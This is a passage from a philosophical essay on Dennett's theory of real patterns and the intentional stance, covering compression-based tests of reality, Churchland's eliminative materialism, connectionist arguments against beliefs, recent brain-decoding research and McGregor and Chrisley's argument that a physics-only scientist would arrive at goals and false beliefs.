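However, most of this saving is in calculation, whereas Dennett defined a real pattern by a saving in bits. A complete record of those 300,000 steps would fill 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. Someone who knew only the first state and Conway's rule could reproduce it without error from about 10¹³ bits. By Dennett's own definition, the physics of this world is therefore a real pattern, and a very efficient one. The chess player's description can't match it as an account of every cell, because it leaves out nearly all of them.

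The chess description does save bits if the data are the moves of the game. In a position with 35 legal moves, recording which one White played takes about 5.1 bits. If you can narrow the choice to about six reasonable moves, it takes only about 2.6. Over a game of 80 moves, that reduces the record from about 410 bits to about 207, plus a little for any blunders. We find this real pattern by treating the machine as a player that wants to win.

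The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who developed Dennett's idea into a general theory of what science describes, measured patterns partly by "logical depth", the number of steps a computer needs to produce the data from their shortest description. This fits the Life example better than description length does, but it also means that the advantage of the intentional stance matters only to predictors that need to limit their computation.

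### Who needs the saving

A Laplacean predictor has no use for either kind of saving, so even if the second reply is right, it can still predict what people do without attributing beliefs to them. Dennett needs to add only that the short cut exists whether or not the Martian uses it.

According to Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Dennett also made a stronger claim in 1987, that beings who could predict people atom by atom would still lack some explanation if they didn't know that the intentional stance allowed much simpler predictions. Wallace sees a close analogy with fluids. Giving the position and velocity of every atom in a small box of water takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. The physics of fluids replaces these with a few quantities that vary smoothly across the box, such as density and temperature, and an equation for how they change. Wallace calls a pattern real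 when theories that include it are useful for explanation and prediction.

But usefulness depends on the user, which seems to bring back Nozick's problem. Wallace's answer for fluids is that the equation follows, at least approximately, from the behaviour of the atoms, and that this is a mathematical fact about the water that would be true even if nobody cared about fluids. Nobody has a comparable derivation for beliefs, and Wallace says that we have at most fragments of a reduction of cognition to physics. Our evidence for the pattern of beliefs is mainly that predictions based on it so often succeed, which is good evidence that there is a pattern but is less informative about why it holds.

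Needing less information matters a great deal to a finite predictor. In Dennett's example, you throw a brick at someone and easily predict that he will duck, because he sees the brick and doesn't want it to hit him. Predicting this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the chemical signals from there to his muscles would be hopeless. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at its normal speed: about 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of firing neurons, 10²² for a model with the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and 10⁴³ for one that followed the random behaviour of single molecules.

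Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, so the amount of computation alone may not rule out the simplest of these models. But a computer of that speed would take more than twenty million times the age of the universe to simulate one second of brain activity at the level of single molecules. These estimates are old and uncertain, and a faster algorithm could change them. Even so, the gap is so large that an AI that predicted people from their neurons would have to leave out most of the physics. It would also have to obtain the data about each person's brain.

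Any predictor that belongs to the world it predicts faces another limit. Suppose an AI has to announce whether Mrs Gardner's guest will drink red wine or white, and he has decided to do the opposite of whatever it announces. Its announcement will be wrong, however much information it has about his brain. It could predict him correctly if it did not tell him the prediction, so the difficulty comes from its influence on him. In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved more generally that no device inside a universe can be right about every feature of that universe, whatever the laws of physics are.

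Such limits mean that no actual machine could be a Laplacean predictor of everything, but they don't show that a machine would need to attribute beliefs and desires to people. A machine that keeps its forecasts secret might still predict one person very well from her neurons, and its short cuts might group her brain states in ways no human would recognise. Still, because a finite AI needs short cuts, it has a reason to look for patterns in what people do, and belief-desire psychology is a short cut that is known to work.

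### Whether too many patterns are real

McAllister thinks that nothing separates real patterns from others, so if any pattern is real, all of them are. He treats any set of data *E* as a sum, *E* = *A* + *R*, where *A* can be any pattern of the same length and *R* is whatever remains. Oceanographers divide measurements of sea level this way. They attribute the bulge at the equator to the Earth's rotation, the broad hills and valleys to differences in gravity, and smaller variations to tides, winds and currents. McAllister argues that since the world produced all the data, something in the world must have produced each part, including the parts nobody has thought to look for.

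This last step is doubtful. Suppose a customer's bill comes to £10 because she bought two books at £5 each. You can write the total as £7 plus £3, but she didn't buy anything for £7. The total has a cause, but not every way of dividing the total matches a division among its causes. In the same way, you could subtract a picture of a cat from one of Dennett's frames and call the remainder noise, but you would have introduced the cat yourself. Describing the frame as a cat plus corrections would almost certainly take more bits than the bit map, so Dennett can say that the frame contains bars and no cat.

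McAllister has a better argument against using compression as the test. Suppose that some structure in the world contributes a pattern to the data, and that a second pattern, which nothing in particular causes, happens to fit the data less well. By changing the other influences on the data, or noise, we could make the second pattern give the shorter description, even though the structure still contributes the first. So the noise partly determines which pattern compresses the data best. Dennett can accept this, since he never claimed that only the most economical pattern is real. But enough noise could also prevent the first pattern from saving any bits, as it does in Dennett's last frame, where the program for the bars is still running.

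A similar problem can arise for beliefs. A patient might be fully conscious but so paralysed that she can't even move her eyes. She surely believes many things, yet there is almost nothing in her behaviour to compress. Dennett's best answer is that the relevant data include what a person is disposed to do. If the paralysis wore off, she would ask for her family and complain about the noise in the ward. This seems right, but then a record of actual behaviour is not enough, and an observer may have to examine her brain to find out what she would do.

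If McAllister were right, the belief-desire pattern would be real, but so would the lectern's supposed belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world. We could not then decide which patterns to use by asking which are real. McAllister accepts that scientists choose among patterns according to their interests.

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse worries that Dennett's test is too lenient in another way. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), he argues that the practice of data science undermines Dennett's inference from a model's simplicity to the existence of a pattern. He has also proposed a different test, based on how much work we must do to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he holds that the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The institute's examples of reading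 too much into data include researchers who saw signs of brain activity in scans of a dead salmon.

The chess player in the Game of Life does well on this test, because one set of rules matches streams of gliders to moves throughout the game. If you needed a new rule for every move, you would be reading the chess into the pattern yourself. For a person, the test would be whether a fairly short set of rules could translate brain states into beliefs and desires. Nobody yet knows whether one could, although a neural predictor might let us find out.

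Millhouse's test is stricter than Dennett's because it concerns the system that produces the behaviour. Dennett thinks that very different processes can produce the same pattern, and he made a second set of frames to show it. He started with blurred bands of dots, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars gradually appeared, although the procedure had no rule for printing bars. He concludes that it can be reasonable to describe both sets of frames as bars and ignore how they were produced.

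That is good advice for someone who only wants to predict the dots. But Millhouse's test is more relevant to explanation, because the two processes would respond differently if you interfered with them. Under that test, though, people's beliefs would seem less real, however predictable they were, if the translation from brains to beliefs turned out to be hopelessly long. Dennett wanted to avoid that result.

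### Whether beliefs add anything to a finer pattern

Even a real pattern might be superfluous once you have a better one. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, give an exact definition of when this happens. Let *K*(*D*) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data *D*, and let *K*(*D* | *P*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *D* when it has *P* as an extra input. A pattern *Q* that carries some information about *D* is dispensable if there is another pattern *P* such that

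1. *K*(*D* | *P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D* | *P*), and
2. *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*).

In words, *P* contains all of *Q*'s information about the data, and *P* is simpler. They illustrate the definition with a file that contains the same 600 megabytes of random digits twice. The first 200 megabytes of the repeated passage are a real pattern in the file. If you add another 200 megabytes of unrelated digits to that pattern, the result still carries information about the file, but it is dispensable because the shorter version carries just as much.

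Suñé and Martínez don't apply this to beliefs, but it can be applied to them. Let *D* be what a group of brokers do over a year, and let *Q* be a description of their beliefs and desires. Let *P* be the Martians' description, which gives the exact physical state of the brokers and everything that will affect them. Given *P*, a short program containing the laws of physics produces *D*, and adding *Q* would not make the program any shorter, so the first condition holds. The second condition fails because *P* is vastly more complex than *Q*, so the Martians' description does not make beliefs dispensable in this sense.

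The same seems to be true of a detailed neural model. Suppose, generously, that a complete description of a broker's beliefs and desires took a million sentences of a hundred bits each, or 10⁸ bits in total. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so a model that gave each of them even a single bit would be a million times longer. You could learn more about the broker from it, including things that his beliefs leave open, so the beliefs don't make the neural model dispensable either, and both patterns would count as real.

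One may object that this result depends on the second condition, which favours simplicity, and that the length of a description has no bearing on what exists. Suñé and Martínez leave open whether reality should depend on this condition or only on compression. Without the second condition, though, two patterns that carried exactly the same information would each make the other dispensable, and we would have to discard both. They also admit that one could make any string of digits a real pattern by inventing data that repeat it, so the data have to come from the world. Data about people's purchases and dinner parties easily meet this requirement.

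A more serious threat to beliefs would be a pattern that was simpler than belief-desire psychology and let us predict at least as much of what people do. A complete simulation of the brain is far too complicated to be that pattern. Dennett's account doesn't rule out that a mature neuroscience might discover a few variables that predict people better than their beliefs and desires do, though he offers to bet against it.

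## The case for replacing beliefs and desires with neuroscience

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) argued that belief-desire psychology is a theory so badly wrong that neuroscientists will one day replace it, as chemists replaced alchemy. A false theory can still be useful, and Churchland thought this one was. Dennett quotes an earlier book in which Churchland called it "a marvelous intellectual achievement" and praised the insight it gives people into one another's behaviour.

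### A theory that could be false

Few people think of themselves as using a theory when they say that a woman took her umbrella because she wanted to stay dry. Churchland replies that people didn't think of their ideas about motion as a theory either, when common sense held that a moving object soon comes to rest if nothing pushes it. Everyday explanations of behaviour rely on rough laws, and he writes some of them out. One is

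if *x* believes that *p*, and *x* believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion or distraction, *x* believes that *q*.

Churchland compares the law about belief with the gas law: if *x* has pressure *P*, volume *V* and quantity *μ*, then, barring very high pressure or density, *x* has temperature *PV*/*μR*. The only important structural difference he sees is that the gas law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, while the law about belief relies on logical relations between propositions. Experience could therefore refute either law.

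Some philosophers object that belief-desire psychology describes how a rational person ought to think, so human lapses do not count against it. Churchland, who attributes a view like this to Dennett, answers that logical relations are no more a matter of "ought" than arithmetical ones, and that we happen to value most of the patterns that the laws of belief-desire psychology describe. His answer is only half convincing, because a person who accepts the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion has made a mistake, while a gas that departs from the gas law has not. Churchland could accept this and still expect neuroscientists to find better standards for good thinking than the ones we have now.

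### What the theory leaves out

Churchland first objects that beliefs and desires explain almost nothing about why we sleep, what goes wrong in mental illness, how a fielder catches a ball on the run, or how we remember the right thing in an instant. He thinks learning is an especially hard case. If learning consists of storing and manipulating beliefs, a baby must already be able to do this to learn anything, yet the baby has to learn how to do it.

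Most of these are gaps rather than errors. Someone who predicts that a colleague will turn up on Tuesday is not trying to explain sleep. Churchland agrees that the gaps do not yet show the theory to be false, but he thinks they show that it is superficial, which makes its falsehood a serious possibility.

He also complains that the theory has not improved. The ancient Greeks explained one another much as we do, and he thinks we are hardly better at it than Sophocles was. People also apply the theory to fewer things than they once did, since they no longer explain storms by the anger of the wind. But they may have stopped attributing moods to the wind because it didn't help them predict the weather, and kept attributing moods to their neighbours because that did help them predict what their neighbours would do. If Dennett is right about what makes something a believer, we should expect this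 pattern.

Churchland's last complaint is the most serious. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together into a single account of how human beings arose and how their bodies work, and beliefs and desires have no place in that account. Pointing out that belief-desire psychology works well in its own domain doesn't answer this complaint, because Churchland is asking how that domain relates to everything else we know.

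A common answer is that beliefs are *functional* states, meaning that a state is a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, nobody should expect to find beliefs in a chemist's account of the brain. Churchland thinks one could defend any bad theory this way. Alchemists said that metals shine and melt because a spirit called mercury is present in them. A clever alchemist might have replied to the new atomic chemistry that "ensouled by mercury" just means disposed to shine, to melt when heated, and so on. He could then have claimed to be describing a level of organisation that chemists had overlooked.

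The comparison is awkward for Dennett, because alchemy seems to pass his test for a real pattern. If you know that a lump of material is shiny, you can predict with fair success that it will melt and not burn, so the alchemist's label can save bits. But chemists kept that pattern, since they still distinguish metals from non-metals, and gave up only the spirits that were supposed to explain the difference. The question is then whether "belief" is more like "metal" or "spirit". If a belief is a pattern in what someone does, it could survive neuroscience as metals survived atomic theory. But neuroscientists might fail to find beliefs if they are supposed to be hidden causes of what people do.

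### A network without separate beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) described how science might fail to find beliefs and desires. They argue that we ordinarily think of each belief or desire as a separate item that can be active on one occasion and idle on another, an assumption they call "propositional modularity". For example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to her office. When she goes, we assume that there is a fact about whether she acted on one of these desires or on both. We also assume that Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

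They then trained a small neural network that seems to violate the assumption. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence, such as "Dogs have fur" or "Cats have gills", as a string of 16 ones and zeros, and adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true training sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" correctly, although neither was among the 16 training sentences.

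Everything the network has learned is in 73 numbers, made up of 68 connection strengths and one adjustment for each of the five hidden and output units. All 16 sentences share these numbers, and no separate group of them stores "Dogs have fur". When the researchers trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, its numbers differed from the first network's in many places, and nobody could point to the ones that stored the extra sentence. The researchers argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network used its information about dogs' fur to answer a question about cats. They also argue that if human memory works like this, nothing in our heads matches our idea of a belief, and beliefs do not exist. They defend only this conditional claim, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell whether memory works this way.

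Beliefs may still exist even if we were wrong about how the brain stores them. Astronomers who gave up Ptolemy's system still believed in planets and concluded that he had been wrong about them, whereas chemists who gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, concluded that it didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart and admit that it is a matter of judgement. They group beliefs with phlogiston because they can find nothing in the network to identify with a belief. The activity of the four hidden units can't be the belief, because it lasts only while the network is processing a sentence, and you have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The network's lasting disposition to produce that activity can't be the belief either, because its dispositions all depend on the same connections, so one can't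 be active while another is inactive.

They concede that the discovery of a hidden code that stored the sentences separately would seriously undermine their argument. Later research on much larger networks makes this possibility look less remote. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a language model's answer about the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome by editing the connections in a single layer, and most of its other answers stayed the same. So a network that learns from examples may store some facts in a way that lets people change them almost one at a time. This result does not show whether brains store facts the same way.

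Dennett doesn't need a hidden code, since on his definition Alice could have both desires even if her brain stored them in the same connections. But Stich points out that Dennett had called himself an eliminative materialist about beliefs as people ordinarily understand them, and wanted to keep only an improved version of the idea. Also, if either desire would have taken Alice to the office, her behaviour may not settle which one she acted on. On his definition, Dennett may then have to say that there is sometimes no answer, which most people would find hard to accept about their own reasons.

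It is also unclear how much of everyday practice depends on propositional modularity. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue in *What is folk psychology?* that philosophers use "folk psychology" ambiguously. It may refer to a theory implicit in everyday talk, or to whatever in people's heads lets them predict one another. Our talk about Alice's reasons may presuppose separate desires even if our ability to predict that she will be at the office does not.

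Ramsey and colleagues add that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that we could describe in terms of units and connections. They infer that in this sort of psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur would not form a genuine kind. Dennett could draw the opposite conclusion, since all these networks give the same answer about dogs. If we can't state what they have in common by describing their connections, we have a reason to keep a description that does state it. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Frances Egan similarly argues that a science can fail to vindicate an everyday idea without showing that it is false. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday idea of tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are none.

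### Sentences as shadows

Churchland's case also needs a replacement for beliefs. He asks his readers to excuse "the lack of actual substance" and imagines a future neuroscience that describes a person's state as a set of "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the solids move and change. A sentence that the person would confidently assert would be a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, like a shadow on a wall. The projection carries some information about the solid, which is why people can communicate in sentences, but quite different solids can have the same projection. Two voters may both say that they want lower taxes, yet react differently to a new candidate because of differences in their brain states that the sentence omits.

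Churchland illustrates how much richer communication could be with the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Even if each fibre could take only one of two states each second, the bundle would carry 2 × 10⁸ bits per second, at least 400,000 times more than spoken English, which carries fewer than 500. He imagines people who connect their brains by radio and stop using language. However, we can't infer from a channel's capacity how much of its information we would need for prediction. Most of it might make no difference to what a person does, just as most of the variation in the monkeys' neurons made no difference to where the cursor went.

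Dennett accepts much of this picture. He agrees that people's mental states look more definite than they are because words are discrete, and he thinks that attributing a belief indirectly measures something spread throughout the brain and body. Unlike Churchland, he does not conclude that beliefs do not exist. A blood pressure reading also reduces a very complicated flow to two numbers, and nobody takes that as a reason to deny that blood pressure exists.

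### What would settle the bet

A neural predictor could support Churchland's case if it predicted people better than the intentional stance does, using a feasible amount of data and computation. It would not have to be Laplacean. Suppose a clinic had a model of Mrs Smith's brain that predicted, better than her husband could, whether she would keep her new job, quarrel with her sister or start smoking again. Suppose also that the model used only a few dozen quantities, none of which corresponded to anything she believed or wanted. The clinic would then not need beliefs and desires to predict what she does. If the doctors could also work out from the model what would have stopped her smoking, they would not need beliefs and desires to explain what she does either. Her husband might still talk about what she wants, much as we still talk about the sun rising.

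Dennett denies that the general progress of science makes such a model likely. Neuroscientists are bound to explain more of the noise in the limit, because they could in principle go all the way down to the neural bit map. But a scheme close to the bit map would take far too much work to use. Dennett expects people to ignore anyone who tells them to give up beliefs for such a scheme, just as they ignore philosophers who tell them to give up tables and chairs.

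This is a good reply to anyone who argues that neuroscience must replace beliefs and desires because it keeps advancing. It has less force against the theory that Churchland imagined, which needed only four or five dimensions and gave good predictions from rough approximations. It also has less force if the people who use the predictions don't have to calculate them. Meteorologists run models with a huge number of variables, and other people read the results on their phones. A neural scheme could be just as unwieldy and still replace our guesses about one another if somebody else ran it.

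However, weather models replaced older ways of predicting rain, such as looking at the colour of the evening sky, without showing that there was no rain. Greater accuracy alone would likewise leave beliefs and desires in place. To refute Dennett, neuroscientists would need a compact scheme that worked for people in general and predicted their ordinary range of behaviour better than the intentional stance does. Its variables would also have to be unlike beliefs and desires. If one of them took a particular value whenever Mrs Smith believed that her train was late, neuroscientists would have discovered what that belief is rather than eliminated it, much as physicists discovered what temperature is.

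### Early predictions from brain scans

Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, reported that they could detect a decision in brain activity up to ten seconds before the person was aware of making it. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, the subjects pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they chose. Letters appeared one after another on a screen, and the subjects reported which letter was showing when they decided. The researchers trained a program called a pattern classifier to distinguish brain activity before a left press from activity before a right press. Its predictions were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

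Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*. They focused on the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, where the earliest signals had appeared.

Much of the discussion of these experiments concerns free will. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* argues that the experiments do not rule out undetermined decisions, and it treats the subjects' choices as choices between options that are tied for best. If the options really are tied, someone who knew everything the subject believed and wanted would have no reason to bet on one hand over the other. The classifier therefore did slightly better than the intentional stance, but only on a question that beliefs and desires cannot help answer. Dennett expects neuroscientists to explain this kind of noise.

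The classifier's inputs were measurements of brain activity, and one could describe its targets as finger movements without mentioning intentions. But Bode and colleagues describe the signals as carrying "intention-related information", and the ten-second figure depends on when the subjects said they had decided. In a later experiment by the same group, subjects chose which of two arithmetic operations to perform on a pair of numbers, a target that is harder to describe as a movement.

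Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, tried to predict people's choices from brain activity recorded while they were not choosing anything. In an earlier version of the study, described by TheJournal.ie (2013), subjects looked at pictures of 100 snacks in an fMRI scanner and then chose one snack from each of 50 pairs. The researchers built a model from 48 of the choices and used it to predict the other two. The predictions were correct 68.2% of the time overall, and significantly better than uninformed guesses for more than half of the subjects.

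We can measure this success the same way as the saving for Dennett's frames of dots. If each prediction has a 68.2% chance of being right, it saves 1 − *H*(0.682), or about 0.1 bits per choice. A classifier that is right 60% of the time saves about 0.03 bits. The snack study is also an odd example of replacing desires with neuroscience, because the researchers were using the brain to measure desires. They predicted choices, and their stated purpose was to find out what people prefer when choice data are missing or unreliable.

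### Newer models of the brain

Researchers now have much more data and much larger networks, and some of their models make little or no use of mental vocabulary. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos, and it needed only a little extra training to do the same for new mice. The model works mainly from the video and needs no description of what the mouse wants or thinks, but it predicts only neural activity, not what the mouse will do.

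In 2025, Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta won a competition with TRIBE, a model that predicts the fMRI responses of people watching films. In March 2026 Meta released a second version, which also predicts brain responses and was trained on recordings from more than 700 people. The inputs are the film's pictures, sound and words, but the words first pass through a language model that has learned from human writing how they are used. The input therefore depends partly on meaning, even though nobody labels the viewers' beliefs.

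Decoders work in the opposite direction, from brain activity to something a person might say or see. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford used electrodes implanted in four people with severe speech and movement impairments to decode the words of sentences they were silently saying to themselves. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got at best about 74% of the words right. In the same year Tomoyasu Horikawa, of the Japanese company NTT, published a method that decodes meanings, as a language model represents them, and turns them into written descriptions of the video clips people are watching or remembering. For clips people were watching, the descriptions identified the right clip among 100 candidates about half the time. In Churchland's terms, both devices recover only a shadow of the underlying brain state.

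A brain emulation is meant to reproduce the activity of a brain's neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model of the fruit fly's brain from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and their connections. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons are involved in starting to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had connected such a model to a simulated fly's body. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its partners in Japan announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. It does not copy any particular mouse's brain, so it cannot predict what a given mouse will do next. The inputs and outputs of these models are neural signals and, for Eon's fly, movements. Researchers describe the results as feeding or grooming, biological terms that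 do not imply that the fly believes anything.

None of these systems comes close to showing that Churchland's bet was right. The models that don't use choices or meanings mostly predict the activity of neurons, or simple behaviour in a fly. The others predict what people choose, say or see, but they learned from examples that researchers had already sorted by choice, word or meaning. This doesn't show that predictors need beliefs and desires. The researchers chose those categories because they wanted to study them, and a model could predict a choice directly from a brain scan without representing a belief.

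A better test would be a contest between a neural model of a person and people who know her well. Both sides would bet on what she will do over the next few months, and the organisers would compare how accurate the predictions were and what resources they required. Dennett would lose the argument if models of this kind regularly won with a practical amount of resources, using a small set of variables that worked for people in general and that nobody could translate into beliefs and desires.

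## A scientist with only physics who arrives at beliefs and goals

A researcher who looked for such variables without any idea of minds might still arrive at something like beliefs and desires. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, argue that in some circumstances she would have good physical reasons to do so. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands causes, statistics and the motion of matter but has no concept of a mind, and who sees animals and people as moving objects.

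They illustrate what she lacks with the Sally–Anne test, which developmental psychologists use to study whether children understand false beliefs. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and while she is away another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a different box. When asked where Sally will look for her marble, young children tend to point to the box it is in now. The ultra-scientist couldn't answer the question at all, because she has no idea what "look for" means. If you asked her which box the Sally object would move towards, she would say she hadn't observed the object enough to know.

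Perhaps nobody could do science without thinking of other people as having minds, in which case the ultra-scientist is impossible. McGregor and Chrisley reply that their argument depends only on whether her reasoning is sound and free of premises about minds. They speak of "goals" instead of desires, and by a goal they mean a particular event that a system can bring about.

### Predicting the middle from the end

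The ultra-scientist receives a blob one centimetre across, unlike anything she has seen. In each trial, a machine places the blob at a fixed spot on the floor and releases a ball bearing at the top of a rugged slope. The ball runs into one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart, and drops out within five seconds. Small differences in the angle and speed of release can change which chute it enters, so the machine uses only settings whose outcome is already known. A line on the floor separates one chute's side from the other's.

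The trial ends after six seconds. The scientist learns which chute the ball fell from, when it fell, and the blob's top speed and final position, but not the blob's path. In over 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the ball's chute within five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed.

She now wants to predict which side of the line the blob will be on at three seconds, a point at which she has never observed it. McGregor and Chrisley give no figure for the top speed, but suppose it is two centimetres per second and the line runs midway between the chutes. If the blob will be under the left chute at five seconds, then at three seconds it can be at most four centimetres from that chute. The line is five centimetres from the chute, so the blob must already be on the left. She can't make the same prediction for one second, when the blob might still be eight centimetres from the chute.

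McGregor and Chrisley call this "temporal interpolation"; it could also be called reasoning from outcomes. The more familiar method is to reason forward from a mechanism. If the scientist had a rule *f* that gave the blob's next position from its present one and the ball's release settings, she could apply it three times to get the blob's position at three seconds. Reasoning from outcomes requires no such rule. It resembles a boundary value problem in mathematics, in which one works out a curve from its two ends and some limits on its shape. People reason this way too. If a colleague walks into the office at nine every morning after a forty-minute train journey, you can tell that he is on the train at half past eight without knowing what he is thinking.

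Since the blob sometimes misses the ball, her prediction is only probable. An appendix to the paper works out how probable, using round figures. In 100 trials, 50 use settings that should send the ball left. The blob misses the ball in 10 of the 100, and the ball takes the wrong chute 1% of the time. In the worst case all ten misses fall among the 50 left-hand trials, and the paper allows one more failure for the ball. The blob then still goes left in 39 of the 50, or 78%. (One per cent of 50 is only half a trial, so the true minimum is 79%.)

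At this stage the scientist is using something like the concept of a goal, because she predicts what the blob will do by considering what would get it under the ball. She doesn't need anything like the concept of a belief, and the ball might simply be attracting the blob as a magnet attracts iron. If she applied the same reasoning to Sally, she would make the young child's mistake. Sally usually ends up holding her marble, so the scientist would expect Sally to go to the box where the marble is now.

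Psychologists have proposed that infants also understand goals before beliefs, but the infants' standard for goals seems to be stricter than the ultra-scientist's. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, nine-month-olds think an animated ball has the goal of approaching another ball if it jumps over a barrier between them. In the model the review describes, infants treat an end state as a goal only if the path to it is efficient given the obstacles. The ultra-scientist would attribute the goal of reaching the chute even to a blob that zigzagged there pointlessly.

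### The closed box

McGregor and Chrisley then add that the slope is inside a lead-lined box that hangs from cables in a vacuum chamber. The front of the box is open when the machine releases the ball and closes shortly afterwards. In a new trial, the scientist waits until the box has closed and then switches on a magnetic field inside it, which diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. She again wants to know where the blob will be at three seconds.

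From her statistics, she would expect the blob to go to the side of chute 2, since it usually ends up where the ball does. But she also knows that anything outside the blob can affect it only through its surface. Once the box has closed, the blob's motion depends on its internal state at that moment and on whatever reaches its surface afterwards. The lead blocks most electromagnetic influences, and in a vacuum there is no air to carry sounds or chemicals. So the field should change neither the blob's internal state nor what reaches its surface. Without the field, the blob would have gone towards chute 1, so she predicts that it will go there now, although the ball will not.

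In the story, she correctly predicts an exception to her own statistics by using those statistics and some physics. The blob behaves as if it wanted to be under the ball and believed the ball was still on its old path. Your colleague might make a similar mistake if a burst pipe closed the office overnight and nobody told him. He would still be on the train to work at half past eight, as usual.

McGregor and Chrisley state general conditions for each stage. A limited description in terms of goals is justified if

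1. given certain starting conditions, the system tends to bring about an outcome *g* at a later time, and
2. the most practical way to predict what it does in between is to combine the starting conditions with *g*.

Something like a false belief comes in if, in addition,

3. an event *E* can occur in between that has no way of affecting the system's behaviour until the end, and that prevents *g* if the behaviour stays the same.

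We should then expect the system to do what would have brought about *g* if *E* had not occurred. McGregor and Chrisley also state this as a principle about two environments, one typical and one not, that affect a system in the same way for a while. If an outcome usually follows in the typical environment, the system will probably act in ways that would fit that outcome in the typical environment, even when it is in the atypical one and its actions prevent the outcome. If we call the typical environment a belief and the outcome a goal, we get the everyday rule that people do what would achieve their goals if their beliefs were true. McGregor and Chrisley call their argument heuristic, and claim that the conditions are sufficient but not that they are necessary.

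### Ants that run the wrong way

Biologists have done similar experiments with ants. A foraging desert ant keeps a running record of the direction and distance back to its nest, called path integration. *Ant Navigation* describes the most conclusive test for it, which is to move an animal on its way home and see whether it still heads for where the nest would be if the animal had not been moved. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, researchers moved ants 50 cm sideways from a feeder near their nest. The ants first ran towards where the nest would have been, for an average of 48 cm or 65 cm depending on the side, and then turned towards the real one.

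The ultra-scientist could predict the first part of the run much as she predicted the blob's error. However, another species raises a difficulty for the principle. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a *Cataglyphis fortis* ant carried from its food straight to the nest entrance runs away from the nest, in the direction that would have led home from the food, even though it is surrounded by the smell of the nest, familiar small landmarks and other ants rushing in and out. McGregor and Chrisley identify a system's beliefs with the most typical state of affairs compatible with what has reached its senses. For this ant, that would surely include being at home. To predict the run, the scientist has to know that the ant's record overrides these signals until it has entered the nest. She could learn that from more experiments or by looking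 inside the ant, but not from a list of what reaches its surface.

### The rolling rock

McGregor and Chrisley also use reasoning from outcomes to criticise Dennett's contest over Mrs Gardner's dinner guest. Dennett seems to let his Martian calculate only forwards, from each state to the next, which they consider somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a rock is about to roll down a rugged slope with a line painted across it halfway down. An Earthling sees that the rock can't get stuck anywhere and predicts that it will cross the line. The Martian calculates every bounce and is amazed that the Earthling was right without knowing any of the details. The Earthling's prediction looks as much like magic as the one about the dinner guest, although nobody thinks that the rock has a mind.

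The Martian has no physical reason to accept the restriction. *The Universe is not a Computer* (2012) proposes treating the whole universe as a boundary value problem, with conditions on the future as well as the past, though it says that work on such a theory has barely begun. The Martian doesn't need such a theory, because the deterministic physics of Dennett's story already allows it to use conditions at both the start and the end of a process to limit what could happen in between.

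The criticism shows that a Martian's astonishment is poor evidence of beliefs, but not that reasoning from outcomes would be enough to match the Earthling's prediction. To reason from an outcome, you must first know what it will be. You can tell from the slope where the rock will end up, and the ultra-scientist has watched the blob in many trials with the same equipment. The Earthling has heard this telephone call only once, and knows what will happen because it understands the words. If the caller had said he was working late, no car would have come. A Martian could collect statistics about telephone calls, but it would first have to sort the calls by what the callers said they would do, and that grouping is a large part of what Dennett thought the Martian lacked.

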